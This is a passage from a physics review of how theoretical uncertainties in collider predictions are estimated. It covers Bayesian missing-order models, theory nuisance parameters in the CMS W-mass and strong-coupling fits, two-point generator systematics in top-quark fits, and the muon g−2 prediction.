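Scale variation gives a range but no probability. Cacciari and Houdeau (2011), in *Meaningful characterisation of perturbative theoretical uncertainties*, tried to supply one with Bayesian statistics, which treats a probability as a degree of belief and updates it as information comes in. They argued that scale variation often works because successive coefficients often have similar sizes. They made this an explicit assumption and dropped scale variation.

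They assume that every coefficient in a series lies between −c̄ and +c̄, where c̄ is an unknown bound, and that all values in this range are equally likely. They also assume that the coefficients have nothing in common except the bound. Before seeing any coefficients, they treat every order of magnitude for c̄ as equally plausible. Each known coefficient then adds information about c̄, and therefore about the coefficients not yet calculated.

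Suppose that physicists know n coefficients and that M is the largest of them, ignoring signs. Under these assumptions, the next coefficient is as likely as any other to be the largest of all n + 1, so it exceeds M with a chance of 1/(n + 1). Below M all values are equally likely, and above M the probability falls off as a power. If the first missing term contains the coupling to the power k + 1, the interval with probability p extends on each side of the prediction by

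M × αᵏ⁺¹ × p(n + 1)/n, if p is at most n/(n + 1)

M × αᵏ⁺¹ × [(n + 1)(1 − p)]^(−1/n), if p is larger

With two known coefficients, n/(n + 1) is 0.667. Both usual choices of p, 68 and 95 percent, are above this, so the second line applies. The multiplier of M × αᵏ⁺¹ is (3 × 0.32)^(−1/2) = 1.02 for 68 percent and (3 × 0.05)^(−1/2) = 2.58 for 95 percent. The table shows how quickly the multipliers shrink as the number of known coefficients grows.

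| Known coefficients | 68% interval | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.56 | 10 |
| 2 | 1.02 | 2.58 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 1.71 |

Cacciari and Houdeau applied their method to electrons and positrons that annihilate into hadrons. The strong-force correction to this process, relative to the leading term, has the coefficients 0.318, 0.143 and −0.413. If only the first two are known, M is 0.318. With the coupling α at 0.118, the next power, α³, is 0.00164. The predicted correction is then 0.03955, plus or minus 0.00053 at 68 percent and 0.00135 at 95 percent. The third term lowers it by 0.00068 to 0.03887, which is outside the first interval but inside the second. Scale variation gave a range from 0.03871 to 0.03980, which also contains the new value but has no probability attached.

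This method has the advantage of using the largest known coefficient rather than the latest. In the toy series from the Higgs discussion, a small f₁ narrowed the NLO scale range, but it would not change the Bayesian interval, because the largest coefficient would still be f₀ = 1.

The probabilities are only as reliable as the assumption about the coefficients. Cacciari and Houdeau used their method to calculate the degree of belief to assign to a conventional scale range, and obtained 46 percent at LO and 90 percent at NLO for a series that starts with one power of the coupling. The later survey found coverage of about 50 percent at both orders for quantities without incoming hadrons, so the LO figure looks reasonable but the NLO figure looks far too optimistic. Coverage and degree of belief also differ in meaning, because a degree of belief follows from assumptions that Cacciari and Houdeau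 themselves say need not be strictly true.

Bagnaschi and colleagues calibrated the method against known results. They let the coefficients grow factorially, as theory predicts for high orders, and divided the coupling by a number λ, chosen so that intervals of a given probability contained the next-order result about that often. The resulting λ was 1 for quantities without incoming hadrons and about 0.6 for proton collisions, where the smaller value widens the intervals.

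For positive W bosons at NNLO and 8 TeV, the adjusted method gives ±1.3 percent at 68 percent probability and ±2.5 percent at 95 percent. If the N3LO correction at 8 TeV is close to the −2.4 percent found at 13 TeV, it lies outside the first interval and just inside the second. Such a result should be uncommon but not shocking, and in that case the 95 percent interval gave better warning than the conventional range. But λ comes from the same small and overlapping sample as the coverage figures.

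### Learning the pattern of a series

Cacciari and Houdeau's original method assumes that each term is smaller than the last by about one power of the coupling, but Bonvini saw that corrections in proton collisions often shrink more slowly. Bonvini's geometric model divides every term by the leading one and assumes that the k-th ratio is no larger than c × aᵏ, where both c and a are unknown. The known terms then help estimate how fast the series shrinks as well as how large its coefficients are. The original method is the special case in which a equals the coupling.

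The geometric model treats upward and downward corrections as equally likely, even if all the known corrections point the same way. *An analysis of Bayesian estimates for missing higher orders in perturbative calculations* (Duhr, Huss and colleagues, 2021) replaces the model's single bound with separate upper and lower ones. In the paper's "abc" model, the k-th term divided by aᵏ lies between b − c and b + c, and a can be negative. The model can therefore describe a series that keeps rising or one that alternately rises and falls. For Higgs production at N3LO, where all the earlier corrections were positive, the abc model's 68 percent interval runs from 47.8 to 51.2 picobarns, compared with 46.0 to 49.2 in the geometric model.

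Extrapolating from a pattern helps only if the pattern continues. In deep inelastic scattering, where an electron breaks up a proton, the first correction is negative. The abc model therefore assigns more probability to a positive second correction, but the second is also negative.

Drell–Yan production is also difficult for these models. At 100 GeV, its corrections were +15.2, −0.3 and −2.4 percent of the leading term. The tightest geometric bound that fits the first two has c = 1 and a = 0.152, which limits the third to 0.35 percent. The actual third correction was about seven times that limit. The model also gives some weight to looser bounds, so its interval is wider, but the first two corrections give no reason to expect a third larger than the second.

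The choice of unphysical scales remains a problem too, because the coefficients depend on them. Bonvini treats the renormalisation scale as an unknown parameter and uses the known terms to weight its possible values. Duhr and colleagues show that in the geometric model this favours scales at which the last correction nearly vanishes. They instead average over the scales with fixed weights.

They tried both treatments on Drell–Yan production at the mass of the W boson. With fixed weights, the 68 percent interval at NNLO was about as wide as the scale variation range that had missed the N3LO result. With Bonvini's treatment, it was much narrower, because the last correction vanishes at one of the scales. A 68 percent interval should miss about one time in three, so one miss would not refute either version. But the accidental cancellation that made the scale variation range too narrow can also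 make a Bayesian model's interval too narrow.

A deeper limit of all these models is that they infer the next term from earlier ones. Cacciari and Houdeau note that their assumption fails when a new production channel opens at a higher order. The survey's coefficients include a clear example, the production of a Higgs boson together with a W or Z boson, which happens mainly when a quark meets an antiquark. Relative to the leading term, the first coefficient is 1.77 in both cases, so any model that uses only these numbers must give both the same forecast. The next coefficient is 2.9 for the W boson but 8.2 for the Z boson.

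The main reason is that at NNLO two gluons can produce a Higgs and a Z boson through a loop of quarks. They cannot produce a Higgs and a W boson this way, because the W boson has electric charge and gluons have none. With two known coefficients, the 95 percent limit is 4.6 under the original Bayesian formula and 7.6 under the version adjusted for proton collisions. The Z boson's coefficient falls outside both limits, while the W boson's is within them. A wide enough interval would have covered the new channel's contribution by luck, but a physicist could have foreseen the channel only by knowing which collisions become possible at the next order.

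## The W boson mass and the strong coupling: treating the missing terms as parameters

Scale variation and the Bayesian models both estimate the next term of a series from the terms before it. Tackmann instead includes the next term in the prediction, with an unknown number as its coefficient. Physicists already handle many experimental errors this way, using nuisance parameters. A nuisance parameter has a true but unknown value and is of no interest in itself, but physicists vary or fit it so that the final answer includes its uncertainty. A theory nuisance parameter stands for an uncalculated term in a prediction.

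### Three demands on an uncertainty

Tackmann says a meaningful uncertainty should have a size that reflects how much physicists know, the right correlations with the uncertainties of other predictions, and a statistical interpretation, such as a 68 percent chance of containing the true value. He calls it "rather embarrassing" that physicists who publish a scale range without a probability leave its users to invent one.

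The first demand conflicts with a common habit of equating a prediction's uncertainty with its distance from the next, better result. Under that definition, nobody could know the uncertainty until someone had calculated the next order. Tackmann treats the size of the next correction as at best a rough lower limit on the uncertainty, because a prediction may agree with a later result by luck.

In Drell–Yan production, the NNLO correction was tiny. A physicist who had used its size to set the NLO uncertainty would have made that uncertainty far too small, as the N3LO result showed.

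### Writing the missing term into the prediction

In the toy series used earlier, the NLO prediction was 1 + α. With a theory nuisance parameter θ it becomes

1 + α + Nθα²

where N is the typical size of such a coefficient and θ is 0 ± 1, meaning that θ has a 68 percent chance of lying between −1 and 1. If coefficients of this kind are typically about 3, the prediction is 1.118 ± 0.042. Unlike the scale-variation range, this one would not shrink if the known coefficient f₁ happened to be small.

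The method depends on a good value for N. Tackmann looked for a general rule and illustrates it with two factors that appear in many predictions, one for a quark meeting an antiquark and one for two gluons merging. Physicists usually expand both in powers of α/4π, and the raw coefficients grow enormously. The rule divides the n-th coefficient by

N = 4ⁿ × C × 3ⁿ⁻¹ × (n − 1)!

The factor 4ⁿ largely cancels the conventional 4π. C is 4/3 for quarks and 3 for gluons, and together with the powers of 3 it accounts for the charges of the strong force. The factorial reflects the growth theorists expect at high orders.

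| Order n | Quark coefficient | Quark θ | Gluon coefficient | Gluon θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −8.47 | −1.59 | +4.93 | +0.41 |
| 2 | −48.6 | −0.76 | −24.0 | −0.17 |
| 3 | −1,387 | −0.90 | −4,066 | −1.18 |
| 4 | −42,015 | −0.76 | −123,979 | −1.00 |

Suppose a physicist knows the quark factor only to second order and takes α as 0.118. The rule gives N = 1,536 for the third coefficient, which makes the uncertainty ±0.0013. The actual third term is −0.0011.

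The gluon column shows why Tackmann does not estimate θ from lower orders. Its second value is accidentally small, and the third is about seven times larger. Using the lower orders made the estimates less reliable overall.

Tackmann tested the rule on many series with known higher coefficients, all from the theory of the strong force. If the rule is right, the true values of θ should scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about 1. The standard deviation was 0.90 ± 0.07 for series of the kind in the table and 1.00 ± 0.07 for a second group, which describes how quantities change with energy and needs no factorial. Both distributions looked roughly Gaussian, with averages slightly below zero.

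This is much better support than scale variation has for its factor of two, but the test was not fully independent of the rule. Tackmann found that the factorial was needed while studying these same distributions, and included a series only if it roughly obeyed the size estimate. A new quantity could also belong to neither group.

Most real coefficients are more complicated than a single number. They may depend on which particles collide or on the momentum of the particles produced, and each independent piece needs its own θ. A kind of collision that first becomes possible at the next order can also have its own θ, so physicists can allow for it before anyone has calculated it. The Bayesian models could not do this for Higgs and Z production.

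The method also lets physicists narrow the range of θ once they have calculated part of the next term, without waiting for the rest. When the error from f₂ is small enough for f₃ to matter, they add a parameter for f₃.

A scale cannot serve as θ because it has no true value. Suppose that two bins of a measured distribution both have f₁ = 1, but f₂ is 3 in one bin and −3 in the other. Changing the scale moves both NLO predictions in the same direction, so no choice of scale reproduces the next order in both bins. With a separate θ for each coefficient, the right values exist even though nobody knows them yet. Experimenters often multiply a scale-variation range by an adjustable number and fit that number to data. Tackmann calls this a "common mispractice", because one cannot measure something that has no true value.

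### Errors that cancel in a ratio

Correlations matter most when physicists compare two similar predictions. If each has a relative uncertainty δ and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the relative uncertainty of their ratio is

δ√(2(1 − ρ))

The square root makes the ratio very sensitive to small changes in ρ when ρ is close to 1. The first two columns of the table follow Tackmann. The third column gives the size of each prediction's own error relative to the error the two predictions share, assuming that each prediction has one error of each kind.

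| Correlation ρ | Uncertainty of the ratio | Own error relative to shared error |
|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | 0.1 δ | 7% |
| 98% | 0.2 δ | 14% |
| 95.5% | 0.3 δ | 22% |
| 87.5% | 0.5 δ | 38% |

If both predictions are uncertain by 2 percent, their ratio is uncertain by 0.2 percent at a correlation of 99.5 percent and by 1 percent at 87.5 percent. Few physicists could tell by intuition which correlation is right. The same difficulty arose earlier with the ratio of positive to negative W bosons, whose uncertainty depended on whether physicists varied the scales together or separately.

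Tackmann argues that errors can be correlated only if they have a common source. If two predictions depend on the same uncalculated coefficient, they share its parameter θ, and changing θ changes both. Their correlation can then be calculated instead of guessed.

The same reasoning applies to the shape of a distribution, because the shape consists of the ratios between its bins. If the errors in all bins are fully correlated, only the overall height is uncertain, but if they are independent, the shape could be almost anything within the range. Both measurements below depend on the shape of a distribution.

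### The mass of the W boson

The Standard Model, the accepted theory of particle physics, predicts the W boson's mass from other measured quantities. The predicted mass is 80,353 ± 6 megaelectronvolts (MeV, thousandths of a GeV), and a clear deviation would suggest undiscovered particles. In 2022 the CDF experiment at the Tevatron reported 80,433.5 ± 9.4 MeV, far above the prediction and in conflict with other measurements.

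*High-precision measurement of the W boson mass with the CMS experiment* (CMS Collaboration, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2026) tested this using a detector at the Large Hadron Collider. The team selected 117 million collisions in which a W boson appeared to decay into a neutrino and a muon, a heavier relative of the electron. The neutrino escapes undetected, so physicists cannot reconstruct the W mass directly. They infer it from the muon's transverse momentum (its momentum at right angles to the beam), whose distribution peaks at about half the W mass.

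The W boson's transverse momentum distorts this peak, and an error in the predicted momentum can look like a change in mass. Earlier measurements at proton colliders corrected the prediction using Z bosons, whose transverse momentum physicists can measure well. That correction relies on an assumption about how strongly the theory errors for W and Z bosons are correlated.

Theorists know a great deal about the form of the missing terms in this distribution. At small transverse momentum, large logarithms make a simple expansion unstable, so physicists use resummation. The theory determines how each unknown coefficient affects every part of the distribution, for both W and Z bosons. Tackmann counts at least seven independent unknown ingredients, while the most elaborate scale-variation scheme available varied only five scales. When the W and Z predictions share parameters, the uncertainty in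 the ratio of their distributions is about ten times smaller than in either distribution alone. Physicists had long expected the uncertainties to cancel in the ratio but had not been able to calculate properly how much they cancel.

The CMS Collaboration used ten theory nuisance parameters, five of them for different ways in which a quark or gluon from the proton can contribute. The team divided the muons by transverse momentum, direction and charge into about 3,000 bins, then fitted the W mass together with about 4,000 nuisance parameters, most of them for experimental effects. In this method, called profiling, the fit adjusts the nuisance parameters for every trial mass to match the data as well as possible, with a penalty for moving them far from their expected values. The fit could thus use the W data to correct the predicted transverse momentum without Z boson data.

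The result was 80,360.2 ± 9.9 MeV, which agrees with the Standard Model. It lies 73 MeV below the CDF value, or about 5.4 standard deviations if the two errors are independent. The table lists the main contributions to the CMS uncertainty.

| Source | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Calibration of the muon momentum | 4.8 MeV |
| Parton distributions | 4.4 MeV |
| Angles at which the muons emerge | 3.2 MeV |
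| Background from other muons | 3.2 MeV |
| Efficiency of detecting muons | 3.0 MeV |
| Limited number of collisions | 2.4 MeV |
| Transverse momentum of the W boson | 2.0 MeV |
| Missing electroweak terms | 1.9 MeV |

The four theoretical uncertainties (parton distributions, muon angles, transverse momentum and electroweak terms) add in quadrature to about 6 MeV. The theory nuisance parameters account for only part of the 2.0 MeV for transverse momentum. That figure also covers the effects of quark masses and of the motion of quarks and gluons inside the proton, which a series in the coupling cannot describe.

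The team tested the result in several ways. In one test, it measured the Z mass using only one of the two muons in each Z decay, treating the other as a neutrino. The measured mass was 6 MeV below the accepted value, with an uncertainty of 14 MeV. In another test, the team replaced the theory nuisance parameters with scale-variation ranges that could move independently in ten intervals of transverse momentum, and the measured W mass changed by less than 0.2 MeV.

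The second test makes the measurement more credible, but it also means that the new method did not decide the outcome, because a sufficiently flexible version of the old method gave the same mass. The disagreement with CDF does not depend on the new method either, since the 2.0 MeV uncertainty would have to be more than thirty times too small to account for the gap.

CMS also did not use the new method for the muon angles. Instead, the team let the fit adjust scale variations, the practice that Tackmann rejects. When it took these variations out of the fit and repeated the measurement for each of them, the mass rose by 2.5 MeV and the muon angles' contribution to the error grew from 3.2 to 3.9 MeV. The 2.5 MeV shift is modest compared with the total error, but larger than the whole contribution from the W boson's transverse momentum.

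The nuisance parameters CMS used were also approximate. They have roughly the right overall effect, but the shape of that effect comes from one order lower. Tackmann found that this approximation gives slightly larger total uncertainties than the full version and nearly the same uncertainty for the ratio of W to Z. When CMS tried the fuller version, the measured W mass changed by less than 2.0 MeV.

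### The strong coupling from Z bosons

Physicists can also use the transverse momentum of Z bosons to measure the strong coupling. The ATLAS experiment, another detector at the Large Hadron Collider, obtained 0.1183 ± 0.0009 this way. That is as precise as the world average of 0.1180 ± 0.0009, which combines many kinds of measurement.

A missing term is a particular problem here because its effect can be mistaken for a different value of the coupling. In the toy series with f₂ = 3, the NNLO value is 1.160 when the coupling is 0.118. A physicist who measured 1.160 and used the NLO formula 1 + α would conclude that the coupling is 0.160. Treating f₂ as an unknown parameter would avoid this mistake, but a single measurement could not determine both f₂ and α. A distribution with many bins can separate them if f₂ and α change its shape in different ways.

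Cridge, Marinelli and Tackmann (2025), in *Theory Uncertainties in the Extraction of α_s from Drell-Yan*, explain that a larger coupling shifts the peak of the distribution for Z bosons, and that missing terms or the motion of quarks and gluons inside the proton can shift it in almost the same way. The estimated error in the coupling therefore depends heavily on the assumed correlations between bins.

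To use scale variation, physicists typically repeat the fit for each choice of scales and take the spread of the results. Each choice moves all the bins together in one fixed pattern, and the true missing terms may not follow any of these patterns. Cridge and colleagues tested both scale variation and theory nuisance parameters on artificial data, using the bins and experimental errors of an ATLAS measurement. They found that scale variation gave an unreliable and "quite arbitrary" uncertainty for the coupling, because the result depended on the recipe for varying the scales.

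The nuisance parameters performed much better in the same study. The data could narrow their ranges during the fit, and Cridge and colleagues expect this to help make the method competitive with other measurements of the coupling. They do not promise that it will match the world average. Motion inside the proton leaves a large uncertainty when physicists fit only this distribution, and reducing it would require lattice calculations, which simulate the strong force on a grid in space and time.

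They conclude that the ATLAS error of 0.0009 cannot be taken "at face value", because it relies on one scale-variation recipe. They also question how ATLAS approximated the highest order, treated the masses of the bottom and charm quarks, and modelled the motion inside the proton. They criticise the size of the error, but the ATLAS value itself agrees well with the world average.

The study has its own limits. It predicts how large the error should be and does not measure the coupling. One of the critics also invented the method that performed best. The study leaves smaller effects, such as quark masses, out of both the artificial data and the fitted theory, so the fits cannot show how neglecting them would affect a real measurement. It also excludes errors in the parton distributions.

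### A simpler version, and photon pairs

Most predictions do not come with the detailed knowledge that resummation provides. Lim and Poncelet (2024), in *Robust estimates of theoretical uncertainties at fixed-order in perturbation theory*, propose a recipe for ordinary calculations. They assume that the next correction looks like the known corrections multiplied by a smooth curve. At NLO,

next correction = (last correction) × (curve in x)

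where x is the measured quantity, such as a particle's transverse momentum, rescaled to a fixed interval. The curve is a quadratic with three nuisance parameters, each expected to lie roughly between −1 and 1. The recipe needs only results that physicists already have, so it adds no computing cost.

The production of two W bosons was a demanding test. The scale-variation ranges at LO, NLO and NNLO did not overlap in any of the distributions that Lim and Poncelet show, because large corrections arise when a quark produced in the collision emits one of the bosons. Using nuisance parameters made the NLO range much wider. It still did not contain the whole NNLO curve, but the curve lay within two standard deviations. For pairs of top quarks, where scale variation is already reliable beyond leading order, the two methods gave similar ranges.

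They also fitted the recipe to 30 known NNLO distributions. The fitted parameters were of order 1, as assumed, and their distribution did not differ significantly from a Gaussian. A quadratic can follow many smooth curves, so the good fits are not surprising. The size of the parameters is better evidence, because the fits could have required much larger values. So far, too few complete N3LO distributions exist to repeat the check one order higher.

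Scale variation fails for photon-pair production at leading order. The leading term contains no power of the strong coupling. Canonero, Cowan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Summary of Aspen discussions on perturbative uncertainties beyond 7-point variations* that changing the renormalisation scale therefore does not change the leading-order prediction, even though that prediction is not exact. Lim and Poncelet list photon pairs among the processes for which nuisance parameters work much better than scale variation, but the improvement starts only at NLO. At leading order their recipe has no earlier correction to multiply, so they give no uncertainty.

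The recipe gives up some of the original method's advantages. It uses the size of known corrections, so if one happens to be small, the range can again be too narrow. Lim and Poncelet accept this because they found it hard to avoid in a recipe that works for many processes, and they report no case of serious underestimation. The correlations between bins are also only as accurate as the assumed curve.

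### What remains a matter of judgement

Physicists still have to choose the sizes and forms of the unknown terms. Suppose they know a missing term is a straight line between x = 0 and x = 1. They could write it as θ₀ + θ₁x and give each parameter an independent uncertainty of 1. The line is then uncertain by 1 at x = 0 and by 1.4 at x = 1. If they write the same line as θ₀ + θ₁(1 − x), the two uncertainties swap places. Both forms can describe any straight line, but they rest on different assumptions about which errors are independent.

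The centre of the range still depends on the choice of scale, because setting an unknown coefficient to zero at one scale means giving it a nonzero value at another. Tackmann replies that if both scales are sensible, the range should cover the resulting difference, and that a range that doesn't is too narrow.

More generally, good data can make these choices matter less. Physicists can double the assumed uncertainty of a parameter, or leave it entirely free, and let the measurement determine it, though they lose some precision. This does not help with a prediction that nobody can yet compare with data.

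Recent work has adopted the method without settling these questions. *Automation of amplitude-level QED resummation with ACRAIC* (2026) applies it to electromagnetic radiation in electron–positron collisions, setting each parameter's size from the largest logarithms in the first omitted term. *Resummed Distribution Functions* (2025) adds the next order's parameters to a fit but must still assume their typical size. *Theoretical and phenomenological aspects of the Electroweak physics WG studies* (2026) lists the method among newer approaches but cautions that theory uncertainties cannot always be defined in strictly statistical terms.

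Canonero and colleagues would keep scale variation and add separate estimates for effects it is known to miss, such as the large factors of π² in Higgs production. They also describe a statistical treatment of "errors on errors", in which the size of an uncertainty is itself uncertain and the resulting distributions are not Gaussian. This treatment would suit a parameter whose N is partly a guess, whereas Tackmann treats the ±1 as a known Gaussian width.

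Fitting the nuisance parameters to data creates another risk, because the fit may adjust them to compensate for an effect missing from the prediction. The agreement with data then looks good and the uncertainty shrinks, even though the form of the prediction is wrong. Tackmann answers that every fit has this problem, and that the nuisance parameters will probably absorb some of the distortion that would otherwise affect the quantity of interest, such as the W mass, because missing theoretical effects tend to resemble one another. This is plausible, but it depends on the resemblance.

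The CMS Collaboration checked part of this by fitting its lower-order prediction, with nuisance parameters, to a known higher-order one. The fitted parameter values were consistent with the true ones. But both calculations treat quarks as massless, so the check could not detect an error from that simplification. In the real measurement, CMS relied mainly on its other uncertainties to cover the effect of quark masses.

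## Top-quark pairs and the muon: when two different models disagree

Theory nuisance parameters work because physicists know the form of the missing term. They don't know it for some predictions, such as exactly how quarks turn into the particles that a detector records. Nobody can derive this from the theory of the strong force, so physicists use rival models, and no series connects one model to another.

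### Strings, clusters and the gap between them

An event generator is a program that simulates collisions one at a time, from the first impact to the particles that reach the detector. Pythia and Herwig are two of the most widely used. Both start from a calculated collision and add a parton shower of radiated quarks and gluons. At low energies the coupling becomes too large for a series to work, so each program switches to a model of how quarks and gluons combine into hadrons.

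In Pythia, as a quark and an antiquark fly apart, the strong field between them narrows into a string with a fixed energy per unit of length. The string snaps, a new quark and antiquark appear at the broken ends, and the pieces keep breaking until only hadrons remain. Herwig instead splits every gluon left at the end of the shower into a quark and an antiquark, groups neighbouring quarks and antiquarks into clusters with no net strong-force charge, and lets each cluster decay, usually into two hadrons. Developers tune both models to data, and both describe many measurements well, but their predictions for the fine structure of jets differ.

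A two-point systematic is an uncertainty set equal to the difference between the results of two alternative models. Physicists commonly treat this difference as one standard deviation. Bailey and Harland-Lang (2019), in *Differential Top Quark Pair Production at the LHC*, see no particular reason to choose that size over a larger or smaller one. Two such models, Pythia and Herwig, are not random draws from a population of possible models, so the difference between their results does not measure how widely possible models vary. Their results could also agree closely because the models share a mistake.

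The difference also does not show how errors in separate bins are related. Analysts usually assume that they all move together, and fit the data by minimising

χ² = Σ [(data − theory − λβ)/(statistical error)]² + λ²

The sum runs over the bins, β is the difference between the two generators in each bin, and λ is a single number that the fit adjusts. Suppose Pythia's result is 3 percent above Herwig's in both of two bins. Changing λ then raises or lowers both bins together. If a third generator's result were 3 percent above Herwig's in the first bin and 3 percent below in the second, no value of λ could reproduce it. A genuine nuisance parameter, as Tackmann uses the term, has a true value, but λ has one only if the true distribution lies on the line through the two programs' predictions.

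### Top-quark pairs at ATLAS

The ATLAS experiment measured top-quark pairs in collisions at 8 TeV and published four distributions: the transverse momentum and rapidity of the individual top quarks, and the mass and rapidity of the pair. Top quarks decay almost at once, so ATLAS used event generators to work back from the recorded particles to the quarks. This step introduced three large errors, each estimated by comparing two simulations. ATLAS compared Herwig with Pythia for the parton-shower error. For the second error, it changed the program that calculates the initial collision, and for the third, it changed Pythia's settings for radiation before and after that collision. In the rapidity distributions, these errors range from about 3 to 9 percent, while the statistical errors are only about 1 percent. The quality of a fit therefore depends heavily on how the generator errors are correlated.

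Bailey and Harland-Lang used the data to improve the gluon distribution of the proton. They judged each fit by χ² divided by the number of data points, which should be close to 1. Fitting the transverse momentum alone gave 0.53 and fitting the pair mass alone gave 0.70, but fitting both together gave 5.73. When they let the parton-shower error take a separate value of λ in each distribution, the joint fit improved to 0.66.

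*Snowmass 2021 whitepaper* (Amoroso, Apyan and colleagues, 2022), a review of research on proton structure, explains the conflict using a similar fit by ATLAS. When the two datasets were fitted separately, the transverse-momentum data shifted the parton-shower error by −1.32 standard deviations and the mass data shifted it by +0.39. Treating the error as fully correlated between the datasets forced the fit to use the same shift for both.

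The MSHT group, one of several that determine parton distributions, fitted all four distributions at once in *Parton distributions from LHC, HERA, Tevatron and fixed target data* (2020). Every row of the table uses the same measurements and a calculation of the same order.

| Freedom given to the generator errors | χ² per data point |
|---|---|
| None: each error fully correlated across all bins | 6.84 |
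| Parton-shower error separate for each distribution | 1.69 |
| Parton-shower error also split in two within each distribution | 1.04 |
| The same freedom for the other two errors | 0.81 |

The fall from 6.84 to 1.69 is strong evidence against full correlation. It does not identify the cause, because the three errors have such similar effects that loosening the correlation of any one of them fits the data well. The further fall to 1.04 is weaker evidence. Bailey and Harland-Lang had tried two ways of splitting the error within the pair-rapidity distribution, where full correlation gave 3.51, a linear split 2.62 and a trigonometric split 1.02. They also chose the exact trigonometric form partly because it fitted better than a more natural alternative, so its good fit is not an independent test.

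With the added freedom of the trigonometric split, the pair-rapidity data hardly constrained the gluon distribution, and its uncertainty returned to about what it had been without them. Bailey and Harland-Lang warn, however, that assuming too strong a correlation can make the gluon uncertainty too small even when the fit looks good.

In the MSHT fit, the treatment of correlations changed the gluon distribution significantly more than replacing the NNLO top-quark calculation with an NLO one did, though the changes generally stayed within the stated uncertainties. The group defends its choice by arguing that it loosened correlations only where they were physically doubtful. It criticises the alternative of fitting only the shapes of the distributions because this discards information about correlations without controlling what is lost.

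Amoroso and colleagues call such adjustments somewhat ad hoc and want the experimenters who made the measurement to vet them. Fits by ATLAS and another group, CT, nevertheless use a separate parton-shower error for each distribution. *Constraining the top-quark mass within the global MSHT PDF fit* (2023) also kept the split within distributions.

### A smaller gap with the same error

Physicists can also make two models agree by choosing what to measure. Ghosh and Nachman (2021) tested this in *A Cautionary Tale of Decorrelating Theory Uncertainties*, using a neural network trained to distinguish jets produced by fast-moving W bosons from ordinary jets. "Decorrelating" here means training this classifier to ignore the choice of generator, not weakening the correlation between bins.

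They first trained a classifier on Pythia alone. At a setting that kept 10 percent of the W jets, its rejection of ordinary jets differed by about 40 percent between Pythia and Herwig. They then trained another classifier alongside an adversary, a second network that predicted from the classifier's output which generator had produced a jet. The training reduced the information this output gave the adversary as far as possible, and the difference fell to about 20 percent. A physicist using the two-point method would therefore have reported about half the previous uncertainty.

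Ghosh and Nachman then tried a third generator, Sherpa, which they had not used in training. The difference between Sherpa and Pythia was nearly the same for both classifiers, even though Sherpa, like Herwig, uses a version of the cluster model. The adversarial classifier also performed worse. The test shows that the two-point estimate can shrink while a real disagreement remains, although the difference between Sherpa and Pythia is not the true error either, because Sherpa is also a model.

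Scale variation failed in the same way. Ghosh and Nachman used LO simulations to train a classifier to pick out collisions that produce a single top quark, and trained its output not to depend on the factorisation scale. The scale-variation range shrank by a factor of two or more, but the difference between the LO and NLO results stayed about the same or grew. They argue that including Sherpa in the training would not solve the general problem, because there will always be another variation that the training left out. They advise physicists not to train away such uncertainties until all the nuisance parameters are known.

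### The muon's magnetic moment

The muon acts like a tiny magnet, whose strength physicists describe with a number called g. The simplest theory predicts that g is exactly 2, but virtual particles raise it by about 0.1 percent. This fractional excess, a = (g − 2)/2, is the muon's anomalous magnetic moment. *Precision Muon Physics* (Gorringe, 2026) explains that the muon is more sensitive than the electron to physics at short distances because it has more mass. A gap between the predicted and measured values could therefore reveal undiscovered particles.

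The Muon g−2 Theory Initiative, a collaboration of specialists, publishes an agreed prediction. The first appeared in *The anomalous magnetic moment of the muon in the Standard Model* (2020), and Aliberti, Aoyama and colleagues (2025) updated it under the same main title. The table gives both predictions, and all values in the table and below are in units of 10⁻¹¹.

| Contribution | 2020 | 2025 | Change |
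|---|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic | 116,584,718.9 ± 0.1 | 116,584,718.8 ± 0.2 | −0.1 |
| Electroweak | 153.6 ± 1.0 | 154.4 ± 0.4 | +0.8 |
| Hadronic vacuum polarisation | 6,845 ± 40 | 7,045 ± 61 | +200 |
| Hadronic light-by-light scattering | 92 ± 18 | 115.5 ± 9.9 | +23.5 |
| Total | 116,591,810 ± 43 | 116,592,033 ± 62 | +223 |

The predicted total rose by 5.2 times the error stated in 2020. If the errors on the old and new predictions are independent, the two predictions are about three standard deviations apart. Roughly 90% of the shift comes from hadronic vacuum polarisation, in which a virtual photon briefly turns into hadrons.

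Physicists determine this contribution in two main ways. They can measure how often electrons and positrons annihilate into hadrons at each energy and add up the rates with weights from theory, or they can calculate it directly with lattice simulations of the strong force. In 2020 the Initiative used the electron–positron data, which gave 6,931 ± 40 for the leading part. The lattice average was 7,116 ± 184, which the Initiative considered too imprecise to use.

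The BABAR and KLOE experiments were already known to have measured different rates of pion-pair production in electron–positron collisions. The Initiative used an estimate that left out each experiment in turn and took half the difference between the results, 28, as an error. This is similar to a two-point systematic, with two experiments in place of two models. Adding this error in quadrature to an experimental error of 28 and a theoretical error of 7 gave the total of 40. The 2020 paper calls the result "conservative but realistic".

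A later experiment, CMD-3, measured the pion pairs again, and its results differed from the earlier data. Aliberti and colleagues concluded that the experiments conflicted too much for a meaningful average and found no scientific grounds for rejecting any of them. They therefore gave no value for the leading part based on electron–positron data and adopted a lattice average of 7,132 ± 61.

The lattice value had risen by only 16 since 2020, so most of the shift in the prediction came from switching methods. The lattice error had meanwhile fallen to a third of its 2020 size. The two methods already differed by 185 in 2020, but that gap was only as large as the lattice error at the time, so it did not look like a conflict. An error equal to the whole gap would still have been slightly smaller than the eventual change of 201 in the leading part.

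The size of the 2020 error mattered because physicists were looking for new particles. The measurement available then, from Brookhaven National Laboratory, exceeded the 2020 prediction by 279 ± 76, or 3.7 standard deviations. Later data from Fermilab brought the experimental average to 116,592,071.5 ± 14.5. This average exceeds the 2020 prediction by 262 ± 45, or 5.8 standard deviations, which is above the five that particle physicists conventionally require for a discovery. It exceeds the 2025 prediction by 38 ± 63.

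The comparison with the measurement tests whether the known particles are enough to explain it, so agreement does not prove the lattice value right. Better evidence comes from separate lattice calculations. The Fermilab experiment's *Final Report on the Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment* (2026) shows that the 2025 reference value is based on three published full calculations. *BMW/DMZ calculation of the hadronic vacuum polarisation for the muon magnetic moment* (Stokes, Cotellucci and colleagues, 2026) has since reported a precision of 0.45 percent, about twice as good as that of the 2025 average.

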